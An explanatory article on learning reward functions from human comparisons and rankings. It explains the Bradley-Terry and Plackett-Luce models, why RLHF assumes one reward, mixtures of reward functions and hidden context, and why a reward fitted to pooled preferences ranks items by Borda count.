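# Learning several human reward functions from rankings when a single one is assumed

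## How a reward function is learned from comparisons and rankings

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour or judgements, instead of being given a goal by a programmer. The system estimates a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour or answer a number, higher for what people want more. Robotics researchers use reward learning to teach robots tasks that are hard to specify, and chatbot developers use it to shape how a language model answers. They usually fit one reward function to everyone's judgements combined.

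Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, illustrate the difficulty with a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit, but it is full, and the robot may knock other fruit off it. The top shelf has some room, but the household keeps cooked meals there. The bottom shelf has plenty of room but holds toys. Two users rank the same runs of the robot from best to worst, and their rankings differ. Neither user is mistaken, since one may want fruit kept with fruit while the other mostly wants nothing to fall. Myers and colleagues argue that a robot that learns a single reward from both users is likely to fail at the task, because the preferences in its data are inconsistent.

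### Why judgements and not only demonstrations

The older way to teach a reward function is by demonstration. A person performs the task, and the system looks for a reward function under which that performance is close to the best possible. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out that a robot arm with many joints is often too hard for a person to steer well. Even a skilled operator may not demonstrate the behavior they want. The paper cites driving research suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do themselves.

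Judging behaviour is easier than demonstrating it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the backflip. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make a similar point about text in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observing that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

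The drawback of comparisons is that a choice between two items gives at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues note, far less than a demonstration. Their system therefore uses demonstrations to form a rough first estimate of the reward function and comparisons to refine it. Rankings can give more information. Six items have 720 possible orders, so ranking them can give up to about 9.5 bits.

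### Trajectories, features and queries

A trajectory is one complete run of a robot or agent, recorded as its states and actions, $\xi = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_T, a_T)$. For the banana task, Myers and colleagues generated 351 trajectories by varying the shelf, the arm's speed, where it grips the banana and the exact spot where it sets the banana down.

To compare such runs the system needs a short description of each. Myers and colleagues describe every trajectory by 13 numbers, its features, which together make up a vector $\Phi(\xi)$. Three of them mark the shelf, one records whether the robot got through the run without dropping anything, and the others concern speed, grip and placement. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features:

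$$R(\xi) = \omega^\top \Phi(\xi)$$

The system only has to learn the weights $\omega$. Someone who dislikes finding bananas among the toys has a low weight on the bottom-shelf feature, and someone who hates a mess has a high weight on the no-drop feature. The reward is a weighted sum of features, but it can still represent nonlinear preferences because the features themselves can be nonlinear. For example, one of the 13 features is speed times one minus speed. This is largest at medium speed, so a positive weight on it favours a robot that moves at that speed.

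For language models, the network computes the features, because nobody can list by hand what makes an answer good. Liu and colleagues describe the standard construction, in which a language model turns a prompt and an answer into a vector (768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2, 8,192 for LLaMA 70B) and a final layer turns that vector into a single score.

In a comparison, a person picks the better of two items, while a ranking query has them order $K$ items from best to worst. In the banana study $K$ was six, and participants clicked on six video clips in order, starting with their favourite. In both cases the system records only the order, so it has to infer from many answers whether the first choice won narrowly or by a wide margin.

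### From rewards to probabilities

People are not perfectly consistent, so a reward function cannot dictate their answers outright. It can only make some answers more likely than others. The standard link for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers item $a$ to item $b$ as

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{R(a)}}{e^{R(a)} + e^{R(b)}} = \sigma\big(R(a) - R(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

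In the Bradley–Terry model, two items with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The item with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, before Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win.

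Only the difference between rewards affects the predicted answers, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. The scale does matter, because doubling all the rewards doubles every gap and makes the predicted answers more consistent. Choices are therefore more confident when the gaps are large, and close to random when all the rewards are nearly equal.

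The Bradley-Terry formula can be derived from a model of human error. Suppose a person has a fixed reward for each item but perceives it with a random error that varies each time they look, and they pick whichever item seems higher at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the function $\sigma$ encodes the comparison noise, and other noise curves would give other functions.

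For rankings the corresponding tool is the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best item from the full set, then the best of what remains, and so on down. At each step an item's chance is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The probability of the order $\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \succ \dots \succ \xi_K$ is

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \dots \succ \xi_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R(\xi_j)}}$$

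Suppose a person's rewards for three trajectories A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these rewards are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The person picks A first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. With A gone, they pick B over C with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.731. The order A, B, C, which matches the rewards, therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.49. The complete reversal C, B, A has a probability of about 0.02.

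With two items, the Plackett-Luce model is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes Luce's choice axiom, a strong condition which holds that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other items are available. Fang and colleagues note that critics find this condition too restrictive, and that researchers keep using it largely because it makes the mathematics tractable.

### Fitting the reward to the answers

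The formulas so far give the probabilities of people's answers for a given reward function. To learn the reward function from the answers, the usual method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function under which the answers people gave would have been most probable.

If 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose A, the best fit is a gap of about 1 between the two rewards, because the predicted share then equals the observed one. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, which would make a result of 73 to 27 unlikely. A gap of 3 predicts that about 95 people would choose A, which would make the observed result even less likely. With many items, the computer fits all the comparisons at once, adjusting the rewards step by step until no small change makes the whole record more probable.

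When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the system adjusts the weights, and Liu and colleagues point out that the problem becomes ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the items' features. The system can generalise because a few rankings of some trajectories determine the weights, which it can then use to score trajectories that nobody has judged.

Maximum likelihood fails when one item wins every comparison it appears in, because a higher reward for that item always fits better and the estimate grows without limit. A finite, unique answer exists only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten something in the other. The method therefore needs some contrary answers, though it doesn't need information about their source. Fang and colleagues describe the common remedy, which is to penalize large rewards.

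### The unimodal assumption

Everything above assumes what Myers and colleagues call unimodality. For comparisons, this means there is one reward function $R$ such that, whenever anyone compares two items $a$ and $b$, the probability that they prefer $a$ is $\sigma(R(a) - R(b))$. Answers to the same comparison differ only by chance. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the same condition as "there exists a reward function" and lists annotators with different preferences as one of the ways it fails.

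$R$ has no index for the person, the task or the day, so the formula assumes one reward function for all of them. If one user ranks the toy shelf above the meal shelf and another does the reverse, then under the model the disagreement can only be random error by one or both of them about a value they share. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects a judgement but doesn't reach the reward model "hidden context", and its leading example is the judge's identity.

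Some refinements model human error more realistically but still assume a single reward function, so they cannot represent two careful people who want different things. Christiano and colleagues allow a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. Others give each annotator a reliability score $\beta$ and use $\sigma(\beta(R(a) - R(b)))$, so that careful annotators count for more.

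Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made this kind of reward learning famous, makes the same assumption in its standard form. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning to score well on that reward model, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the starting model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks where a program can verify the answer, but it remains the part that deals with preferences.

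InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on GPT-3, is a well-documented example. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The developers split each ranking into all its pairs, which makes 6 pairs from four answers and 36 from nine, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a single reward model to all the contractors' comparisons. The model's input is the prompt and the answer, with no information about who did the ranking. Liu and colleagues write that this standard setup "implicitly assumes homogeneous feedback".

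The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed on only about 60% of choices among four options, where guessing would give 25%. These rates alone don't show whether labelers disagree because they make random errors or because they have different preferences. If each labeler independently has an 84% chance of picking the better answer on every pair, two labelers will agree about 73% of the time. Two labelers chosen at random will also agree about 73% of the time if no one makes errors but 84% of labelers always prefer one answer and 16% always prefer the other.

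Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, leaving the reward implicit in the language model's probabilities. Liu and colleagues note that it still relies on one latent reward and the Bradley-Terry link. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) objects that DPO replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one, "not with a theory of whose preferences count".

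### A mixture of reward functions

The natural repair is to give $R$ the index it lacks. Myers and colleagues assume that $M$ reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_M$ lie behind the data, each with its own weights $\omega_m$. Each response comes from one of these, the $m$-th with probability $\alpha_m$, and the system never finds out which. The probability of a ranking $x = (\xi_1 \succ \dots \succ \xi_K)$ in reply to a query $Q$ is then

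$$P(x \mid Q) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R_m(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R_m(\xi_j)}}, \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m = 1$$

Each reward function in the mixture is a mode, and its mixing coefficient $\alpha_m$ is the share of responses that come from it. When $M = 1$, the formula reduces to the ordinary Plackett-Luce model, so the unimodal assumption is a special case. Different modes need not correspond to different people. Myers and colleagues give the example of a usually timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry, and whose responses would therefore come from two modes. "Multimodal" here means that the data come from several distinct reward functions. It does not refer to images or sound, or to a single reward function with several peaks.

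Suppose 60% of responses about the three earlier trajectories come from a mode with rewards 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and 40% come from a mode with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The order A, B, C then has probability 0.6 × 0.486 + 0.4 × 0.024, or about 0.30. The reverse order is second most likely at about 0.21, and the other four orders each have a probability between 0.10 and 0.14. No single reward function can produce this pattern under Plackett-Luce, because the reverse of the most probable order is always the least probable.

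## Where more than one reward function comes from

A mode in a mixture could represent half of a company's customers or one person's answers on bad mornings. The difference matters because the right fix for inconsistent answers depends on their cause, and may be adding a second reward function or a missing input, or just collecting more data.

The most obvious cause is that people want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers, most of them well off, whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This benefits the majority a little but deprives poorer students of information they need to work out how to pay for college.

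One person can also want different things at different times, like a usually timid driver who becomes aggressive when in a hurry. Developers create some of the inconsistency when they pool data. If one group of raters judges answers by helpfulness and another by harmlessness, and nobody records which instruction applied, the pooled data contain two reward functions even if all the raters have the same values.

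Sometimes the judge knows a fact that is missing from the model's input. Someone rating a restaurant suggestion may know that it is Monday and the place is closed. That person has one reward function, and a model that received the date could learn it. Finally, people misread things and click the wrong button, so their answers vary even when their preferences stay the same.

### One notation for all of these cases

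Siththaranjan and colleagues put all these causes under the heading of hidden context. They write the worth of an item as $u(a, z)$, where $a$ is the item and $z$ is the hidden context. Each comparison comes with a value of $z$ drawn from some distribution $D_z$. The probability that $a$ beats $b$ is then an average over the hidden part:

$$p(a \succ b) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_z}\big[O(a, b, z)\big]$$

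$O$ is 1 if $u(a,z) > u(b,z)$, 0 if $u(a,z) < u(b,z)$, and ½ if the two are equal. Apart from ties, $z$ determines the choice, so all the randomness comes from $z$. In the college example, $z$ records whether the customer has a high or a low income. If the 80% of customers with high incomes all prefer other content and the rest all want to read about the grant, the reward model's data show an 80 to 20 split but don't show that income explains it.

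In the other cases only the meaning of $z$ changes, and it can be the driver's hurry, the instruction to the raters, or the date. For plain noise, $z$ is a list of random errors, one for each item, and $u(a, z) = \mu(a) + z(a)$, where $\mu(a)$ is how much the person actually values the item. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry, and Gumbel errors give Bradley-Terry itself. For a mixture of reward functions, $z$ contains both the mode $m$ and a fresh set of Gumbel errors, and the worth of an item is $R_m(a) + z(a)$.

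This general notation hides differences that matter in practice, such as how long $z$ lasts. A person's income stays the same through a session, a person may be in a hurry for an afternoon, and a slip of attention lasts one click. All three can give the same $p(a \succ b)$, but they produce different patterns across one person's answers. Over ten answers, someone who firmly prefers $a$ picks it every time, while someone who prefers $a$ but errs one time in five picks it about eight times.

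The notation also doesn't distinguish the values of $z$ that a system should respect from those it should ignore. An 80 to 20 split against the Pell Grant might mean that a fifth of the customers need the information, or that a fifth of the clicks were careless. The formula is the same in both cases, but leaving out the grant information hurts people only in the first.

### Uncertainty about a single reward

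A system with little data may hold several candidate reward functions and a probability for each. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, produces this kind of result. The probabilities represent uncertainty about one reward function, not each function's share of the responses, even though the result looks like a mixture.

To see the difference, take again the two reward functions that give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0 or of 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Under either interpretation, the first person to compare A with C picks A with probability 0.58. Suppose they do pick A, and a second person now answers the same question. If everyone shares one reward function, the first answer is evidence about which it is. The probability of the first candidate rises from 60% to 92%, and the chance that A wins again rises to 0.82. If people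 really are split 60 to 40, the second person is a fresh draw and the chance stays at 0.58. After a thousand people have answered, A's share will be near 88% or 12% if there is one reward function, and near 58% if there are two. (A share of 58% would also fit some third reward function with a gap of about 0.3 between A and C, so this test only works when the candidates are known.)

More data doesn't always remove the uncertainty. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, point out that infinitely many reward functions make any behaviour optimal, including one that is zero everywhere. But each of these reward functions is consistent with all of the behaviour, whereas a mode in a mixture only has to account for its own share of it.

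### One reward with several good behaviours

People can also behave differently while wanting the same thing. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020) ran a small test of this in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, using simulated agents that cross a grid with puddles in the middle. One agent ignores the puddles. Three others go round them: one always sets off upwards, one always sets off downwards, and one picks a direction at random. The upper and lower detours are very different paths, but they are equally good under the same reward function. A method that grouped agents by their paths could easily report three reward functions where there are two. The grouping also affects the estimated reward weights. Ramponi and colleagues' algorithm failed to recover the right weights from the upward agent alone, but succeeded when it pooled the agents that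 avoid the puddles.

One way to tell indifference from a real split in comparisons is to make one option very slightly better. The lecture slides *Random Utility Models 2* give an example, which they credit to the economist Gerard Debreu. Half of the choices between holidays in Rome and Paris go to each city, and everyone prefers Paris plus a dollar to Paris alone. If people were indifferent between the cities, adding the dollar would make them all choose Paris. In the example, the choices stay evenly split, as they would if some people firmly preferred Rome and others Paris. The same test works in the puddle world, where if the upper detour is shortened by one step, agents that care only about puddles and distance will all take it.

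### Known objectives without weights

Designers often know what the objectives are and only have to decide how much each one counts. The owner of a kitchen robot, for example, can measure its speed and count its breakages, but she has to decide how many extra seconds she would accept to avoid breaking a plate. That decision sets the weights, and the weighted sum is a single reward function. There is no hidden mode to infer, since both objectives are measured on every run.

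The pooled ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness look like a mixture only because they lack labels saying which objective each rating is for. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues note that data with labelled objectives split into separate, ordinary learning problems. If restoring the labels shows that raters agree within each objective, there are no further modes to explain. Developers still have to weigh the objectives against each other, and they can't get the weights from these ratings because no rater was asked to trade one objective off against the other.

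### Why sorting the data by person is not enough

One could record who gave each answer and fit a separate reward function to each person, but this spreads the data thinly. If 40 people give 600 rankings for the banana task, each person's 13 weights have to be estimated from an average of 15 rankings. If there are really two modes of equal size, each mode's weights could be estimated from about 300. Ramponi and colleagues make the same argument about demonstrations. They argue that there are usually far fewer intentions than people, so solving a separate problem for each person does badly when each has given only a few examples.

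Their own method does assume that the system knows who produced each trajectory. It also assumes that each person has one reward function, and then groups the people. They tested it on 14 Twitter accounts to learn what makes users repost a tweet. With the number of groups set to three, the algorithm put four accounts that often repost popular tweets in one group and six that seldom repost anything in another. The third group held a bot, a company and two HR managers, which reposted nearly everything popular. The grouping is sensible, but it can't be checked because the users' true intentions are unknown.

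The assumption that each person has one reward function is the weaker part. An HR manager might repost job adverts during the day and jokes in the evening, and a method that groups accounts would have to treat both as one intention. In a driving experiment by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, one person drove a simulated car in four different styles, so sorting the data by driver would not have separated them.

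Labelling the modes by hand is generally no easier. The preferred shelf is an obvious label in the banana task, but Myers and colleagues point out that in driving data it is unclear what should count as aggressive or timid. The order of the demonstrations can help a little. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) assumes that the reward function behind each demonstration follows a Markov chain, in which the current mode sets the probabilities for the next one. If a driver in a hurry has a 90% chance of still being in a hurry on the next run, each run is evidence about the mode of its neighbours. Myers and colleagues' mixture draws the mode afresh for every response, so it can't use this evidence.

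### Inverse reinforcement learning with several intentions

Much of the thinking about multiple reward functions began with learning from demonstrations. Earlier research on learning from several teachers mostly assumed that they shared a reward function and differed in reliability. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues instead assumed that unlabelled trajectories came from a limited number of intentions, each with its own reward weights. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which intention produced each trajectory and refitting each intention's reward weights.

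They first tried it on a puddle world with 12 trajectories, five from an agent that avoids puddles and seven from one that ignores them. They allowed five clusters, and the algorithm found two distinct behaviours, with the other three clusters being copies. It gave one ambiguous path a 30% chance of coming from the puddle-avoider, which is reasonable because an agent that ignores puddles will sometimes avoid them by chance.

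The driving experiment tested whether separating the modes improves performance. The four styles were those of a safe driver, a "student" who avoids collisions but doesn't mind leaving the road, and two drivers who hit every car, one staying on the road and one not. The system then saw a new stretch of student driving and had to drive in a way the student would approve of. It did better when it had clustered the old data than when it treated all the data as one driver's or ignored it. Because the styles are so strongly opposed, the result shows that pooling hurts when modes conflict outright, but it is weaker evidence about people whose tastes differ by degrees.

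Other researchers extended the idea. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) uses the same model for a single expert doing different tasks and for different experts doing the same task. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim (2012) used a Dirichlet process prior, so the number of reward functions doesn't have to be fixed in advance. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also infers that number, using a neural network that has one part shared by all intentions and adds further parts as new intentions appear. These methods all need demonstrations, whereas Myers and colleagues' mixture needs only rankings.

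### The red bus and the blue bus

Economists met the same problem when they tried to predict how people travel. Their basic tool, the multinomial logit, is the first step of the Plackett-Luce model, so it obeys Luce's choice axiom. The odds between any two options therefore stay fixed regardless of which other options are available, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

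Suppose a car and a bus take equally long and half of the commuters choose each. The bus company then paints half of its blue buses red. Nobody has a reason to change, so the car should keep its half. But the logit now has three options with equal rewards, so it gives the car only a third, as Bierlaire shows in *Nested logit models*. In the logit, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, so the red bus takes as many passengers from the car as from the blue bus. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) say that in RLHF this property amounts to assuming one utility function for all users.

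A mixture removes most of the problem. Suppose half the commuters have a reward of 3 for the car and 0 for any bus, and the other half have 0 for the car and 3 for any bus. With one colour of bus, the car's overall share is 50%. With two colours, it is 91% in the first group and 2% in the second, or about 47% overall. The independence property still holds within each group, but not for the population, where adding the second colour raises the odds of the car against a blue bus from 1 to about 1.75.

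But a single commuter who wavers each morning between driving and taking the bus, and never cares about the bus's colour, would also drive on half of the trips, so the puzzle doesn't prove that there are two groups. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues model cases like this by letting the random parts of the utilities be correlated, so that someone who picks a blue bus probably likes red ones too.

Economists' own remedy, the mixed logit, dates from 1980. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, define it as a logit averaged over a distribution $G$ of weights. In the notation used here for rewards,

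$$P(i) = \int \frac{e^{\omega^\top \Phi(i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{\omega^\top \Phi(j)}} \, dG(\omega)$$

If $G$ allows only $M$ different sets of weights, this is a latent class model, and its choice probabilities match those of the first choice in a mixture of $M$ Plackett-Luce models. McFadden and Train attribute the variation to unrecorded features of the options and unmeasured traits of the people, both of which count as hidden context. Brownstone and Train (1999), in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*, used such models because they don't have the independence property, which would make a new product draw customers from each existing product in proportion to that product's share.

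McFadden and Train also proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any model in which people maximise a partly random utility, as closely as desired. That makes it very useful for prediction, but also means that a good fit is poor evidence that the modes are real groups of people. The theorem doesn't establish how many modes to use or whether the data can determine their weights.

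## What one reward function becomes when fitted to mixed data

Maximum likelihood returns a reward for every item even when the answers come from several modes, and these rewards look just like ones fitted to a single person's answers. For comparisons, the rewards provably rank the items by Borda count under three conditions. An item's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other items.

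The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked lower. A candidate's total is therefore the number of two-way contests they win on each voter's ranking, added up over the voters.

### Predicted wins and observed wins

Suppose people compare every pair of items equally often, and let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins. The best-fitting rewards minimise the loss

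$$L(r) = -\sum_{a<b}\Big[p(a,b)\log\sigma(r_a-r_b) + p(b,a)\log\sigma(r_b-r_a)\Big]$$

To find the minimum, raise one reward $r_a$ slightly and see how the loss changes. Only the pairs that contain $a$ matter. The pair of $a$ and $c$ changes the loss at the rate $\sigma(r_a - r_c) - p(a,c)$, which is the predicted share of wins minus the observed share. At the minimum these differences add up to zero for every item, so

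$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c) \qquad \text{for every item } a$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted reward predicts for $a$ if $a$ is compared once with every other item, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets on average. The fit can be wrong about every pair as long as each item's total is correct.

The ordering follows from adding ½ to both sides, as if each item also met itself and tied. The left side is then $f(r_a)$, where $f(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r_c)$ is the same function for every item because it sums over all of them. Because $f$ rises with $t$, an item with more observed wins must have a higher reward. Dividing the observed wins by the number of opponents gives the Borda count, so rewards and Borda counts rank the items in the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this still holds when the developer penalises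 large rewards, which adds a term that also rises with $r_a$.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the win-matching result back to Zermelo's 1929 paper. Zermelo and several later authors assumed that the answers came from a Bradley-Terry model, but the derivation does not depend on that assumption. It holds for any shares $p(a,b)$, including averages over people, moods or instructions, which is why Siththaranjan and colleagues could apply it to hidden context.

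They also checked this in a small simulation where items are numbers between 0 and 1. An item below 0.8 is worth its own value to everyone, while an item of 0.8 or more is worth twice its value to half the people and nothing to the rest. Averaged over people, every item is worth its own value, so item 1 is the best. The learned reward instead followed the Borda count, the share of comparisons an item wins. That share is about 55% for item 1, the same as for item 0.45, and about 90% for an item just below 0.8.

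The theorem assumes unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs, and an unrestricted reward class, meaning that each item can receive any reward. Unlimited data matters least. It makes the observed shares equal the true ones, but the ordering also holds for a finite set of votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) states the theorem for any collection with the same number of votes for every pair.

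### A majority favourite that comes second

Suppose 60% of people rank three items in the order A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so its Borda count is 0.6. B wins 40% of the time against A and always against C, which gives 0.7. C wins 40% of the time against A and never against B, which gives 0.2.

With A's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. They predict the following results:

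| Comparison | Observed | Predicted by the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is off by about 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel for each item. For example, A's predicted win rate is too low against B and too high against C by the same amount.

The fitted reward function ranks B highest even though 60% of people prefer A to B. If the developer drops C from the data, only the comparison between A and B is left, and A's reward is about 0.41 higher than B's, although no one's preferences have changed. Including C puts B ahead because everyone prefers B to C, while 40% of people prefer C to A.

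B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes this as the general tendency of Borda count, which favours widely acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others reject. A group that has to share one outcome may want this. The survey also reports the standard complaint that Borda count rewards bland answers.

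The reward gap between B and A is small, but training can magnify it. The last step of RLHF, if solved exactly, multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. If A and B start equally likely, a gap of 0.31 makes B about 1.4 times as likely as A when $\beta$ is 1, and about 21 times as likely when $\beta$ is 10.

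Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. In the example, A would then win both of its comparisons and, with the usual penalty on large rewards, get the highest reward. According to the survey, keeping only the majority's choice changes the voting rule from Borda count to Copeland's, which ranks items by how many majority contests they win.

### Uneven sampling

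Real datasets rarely contain every pair equally often. If $w_{ac}$ is how often people compare $a$ with $c$, the condition at the optimum becomes

$$\sum_{c \neq a} w_{ac}\,\sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} w_{ac}\,p(a,c)$$

Predicted wins still match observed wins, but a pair that people compare more often counts for more. In the 60–40 example, if people compare A with B twice as often as either of the other pairs, the fitted rewards of A and B are equal. If they compare A with B more often than that, A comes first. The developer's choice of questions can therefore change which option comes first even when no one's preferences change.

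A version of the theorem still holds if the developer forms each pair by drawing two items independently from the same distribution, even one that favours some items. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* shows that the fitted reward then orders the items by their chance of beating an item drawn from that distribution. In the example, B stays ahead of A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws.

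For language models, the items are usually model-generated answers, and a model may phrase one answer in dozens of ways. The survey warns that these near-duplicates can change the rewards of other answers, even though they add almost no information about what people want. If C were a refusal that the model words in many ways, those refusals would make up more of the draws and raise B's reward relative to A's.

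With other sampling patterns, the fitted order can also differ from the order of the items' win rates. For example, a fourth item, D, could be added to the 60–40 example and compared only with C, which it beats 70% of the time. D's win rate would be higher than A's 60%, but its fitted reward would be about −0.39, below A's reward of 0. Adjusting for D's weak opponent is one of the Bradley-Terry model's strengths. But nobody has compared D with A or B, so its place relative to them depends entirely on the assumption that one reward function explains all the answers.

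Uneven sampling can be especially misleading when no single reward fits the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers in two groups, where a base model produces some answers much more often than others. People's true preferences lean towards the first group on a log-odds measure, but that group's average fitted reward is lower than the second group's.

### Rewards built from features

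The theorem lets every item have its own reward, but for the banana robot the fit can only adjust 13 feature weights. The condition at the optimum is then

$$\sum_a \Phi(a)\,\big[\text{predicted wins of } a - \text{observed wins of } a\big] = 0$$

The fitted reward has to satisfy one equation for each feature. One of the robot's features marks the toy shelf, so a reward fitted to comparisons would predict the right total number of wins for all the trajectories that end there, but it could still overrate some of them and underrate others. Because there are at most 13 such equations for 351 trajectories, the fitted reward may not follow the Borda order even when every pair appears equally often.

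*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the resulting prediction error into two parts. One part arises because the features don't distinguish some items that people do. The other arises because no single reward can reproduce the comparisons between items that the features do distinguish. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more contradictions.

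In their experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest with a medium number of features. The extra error with more features must come from something like limited data or limits on the reward's size, because with unlimited data and a perfect fit, a model could give any added feature a weight of zero and do no worse.

### Opposed groups that look indifferent

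Suppose half the people like fast robots and half like slow ones, equally strongly. With speed measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the first group's reward is 3 times the speed and the second group's is −3 times the speed. When they compare the fastest run with the slowest, 95% of the first group's answers and 5% of the second group's favour the fast one, so the pooled answers split evenly.

The same happens for every pair of runs. If one group's reward gap between $a$ and $b$ is $d$, the other's is $-d$, so

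$$p(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the two groups are equally large and have exactly opposite weights, the best fit is a reward of zero for every item, however many features there are. Since $e^0 = 1$, training a language model on this reward would ideally leave the model unchanged.

A reward of zero would be correct if nobody cared about speed, but here everyone cares a lot. The pooled comparisons would be the same in both cases, although the developer can distinguish them using rankings of three or more items.

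When the groups are unequal, the fitted reward still favors the majority's preference, but by a smaller gap. If 60% of the answers come from people who like speed, the fast run wins about 59% of comparisons and the fitted gap is 0.37 instead of 3. The gap stays below 0.41 however strongly both groups feel, because the fast run can never win more than 60% of the time. A mild preference that everyone shares could produce the same fitted gap.

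An even split can also mean that people can't see the difference. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) separates comparisons that are hard because the items are about equally good from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. Hurried raters may choose an answer with a subtle factual error as often as a correct one, even though all of them would prefer the correct one if they noticed the error. The Bradley-Terry model represents this case, too, as a small reward gap.

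### When the fit recovers average utility

In one important case, a reward function fitted to pooled data still ranks items by their average utility $\bar u(a)$, the mean of an item's worth over all people or contexts. Each person's valuation of an item differs from this average by some deviation $\epsilon(a)$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking holds if the deviations are independent from item to item and all have the same distribution. The proof also requires a mild technical condition, which uniform and normal deviations meet.

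To see why, suppose item $a$ has a higher average utility than item $b$. Because their deviations follow the same distribution, $a$ is at least as likely as $b$ to beat any third item $c$. It is also more likely to beat $b$ than to lose to it. Its Borda count is therefore higher, and so is its fitted reward. Only the order is guaranteed, and the gaps between fitted rewards may be larger or smaller than those between the average utilities.

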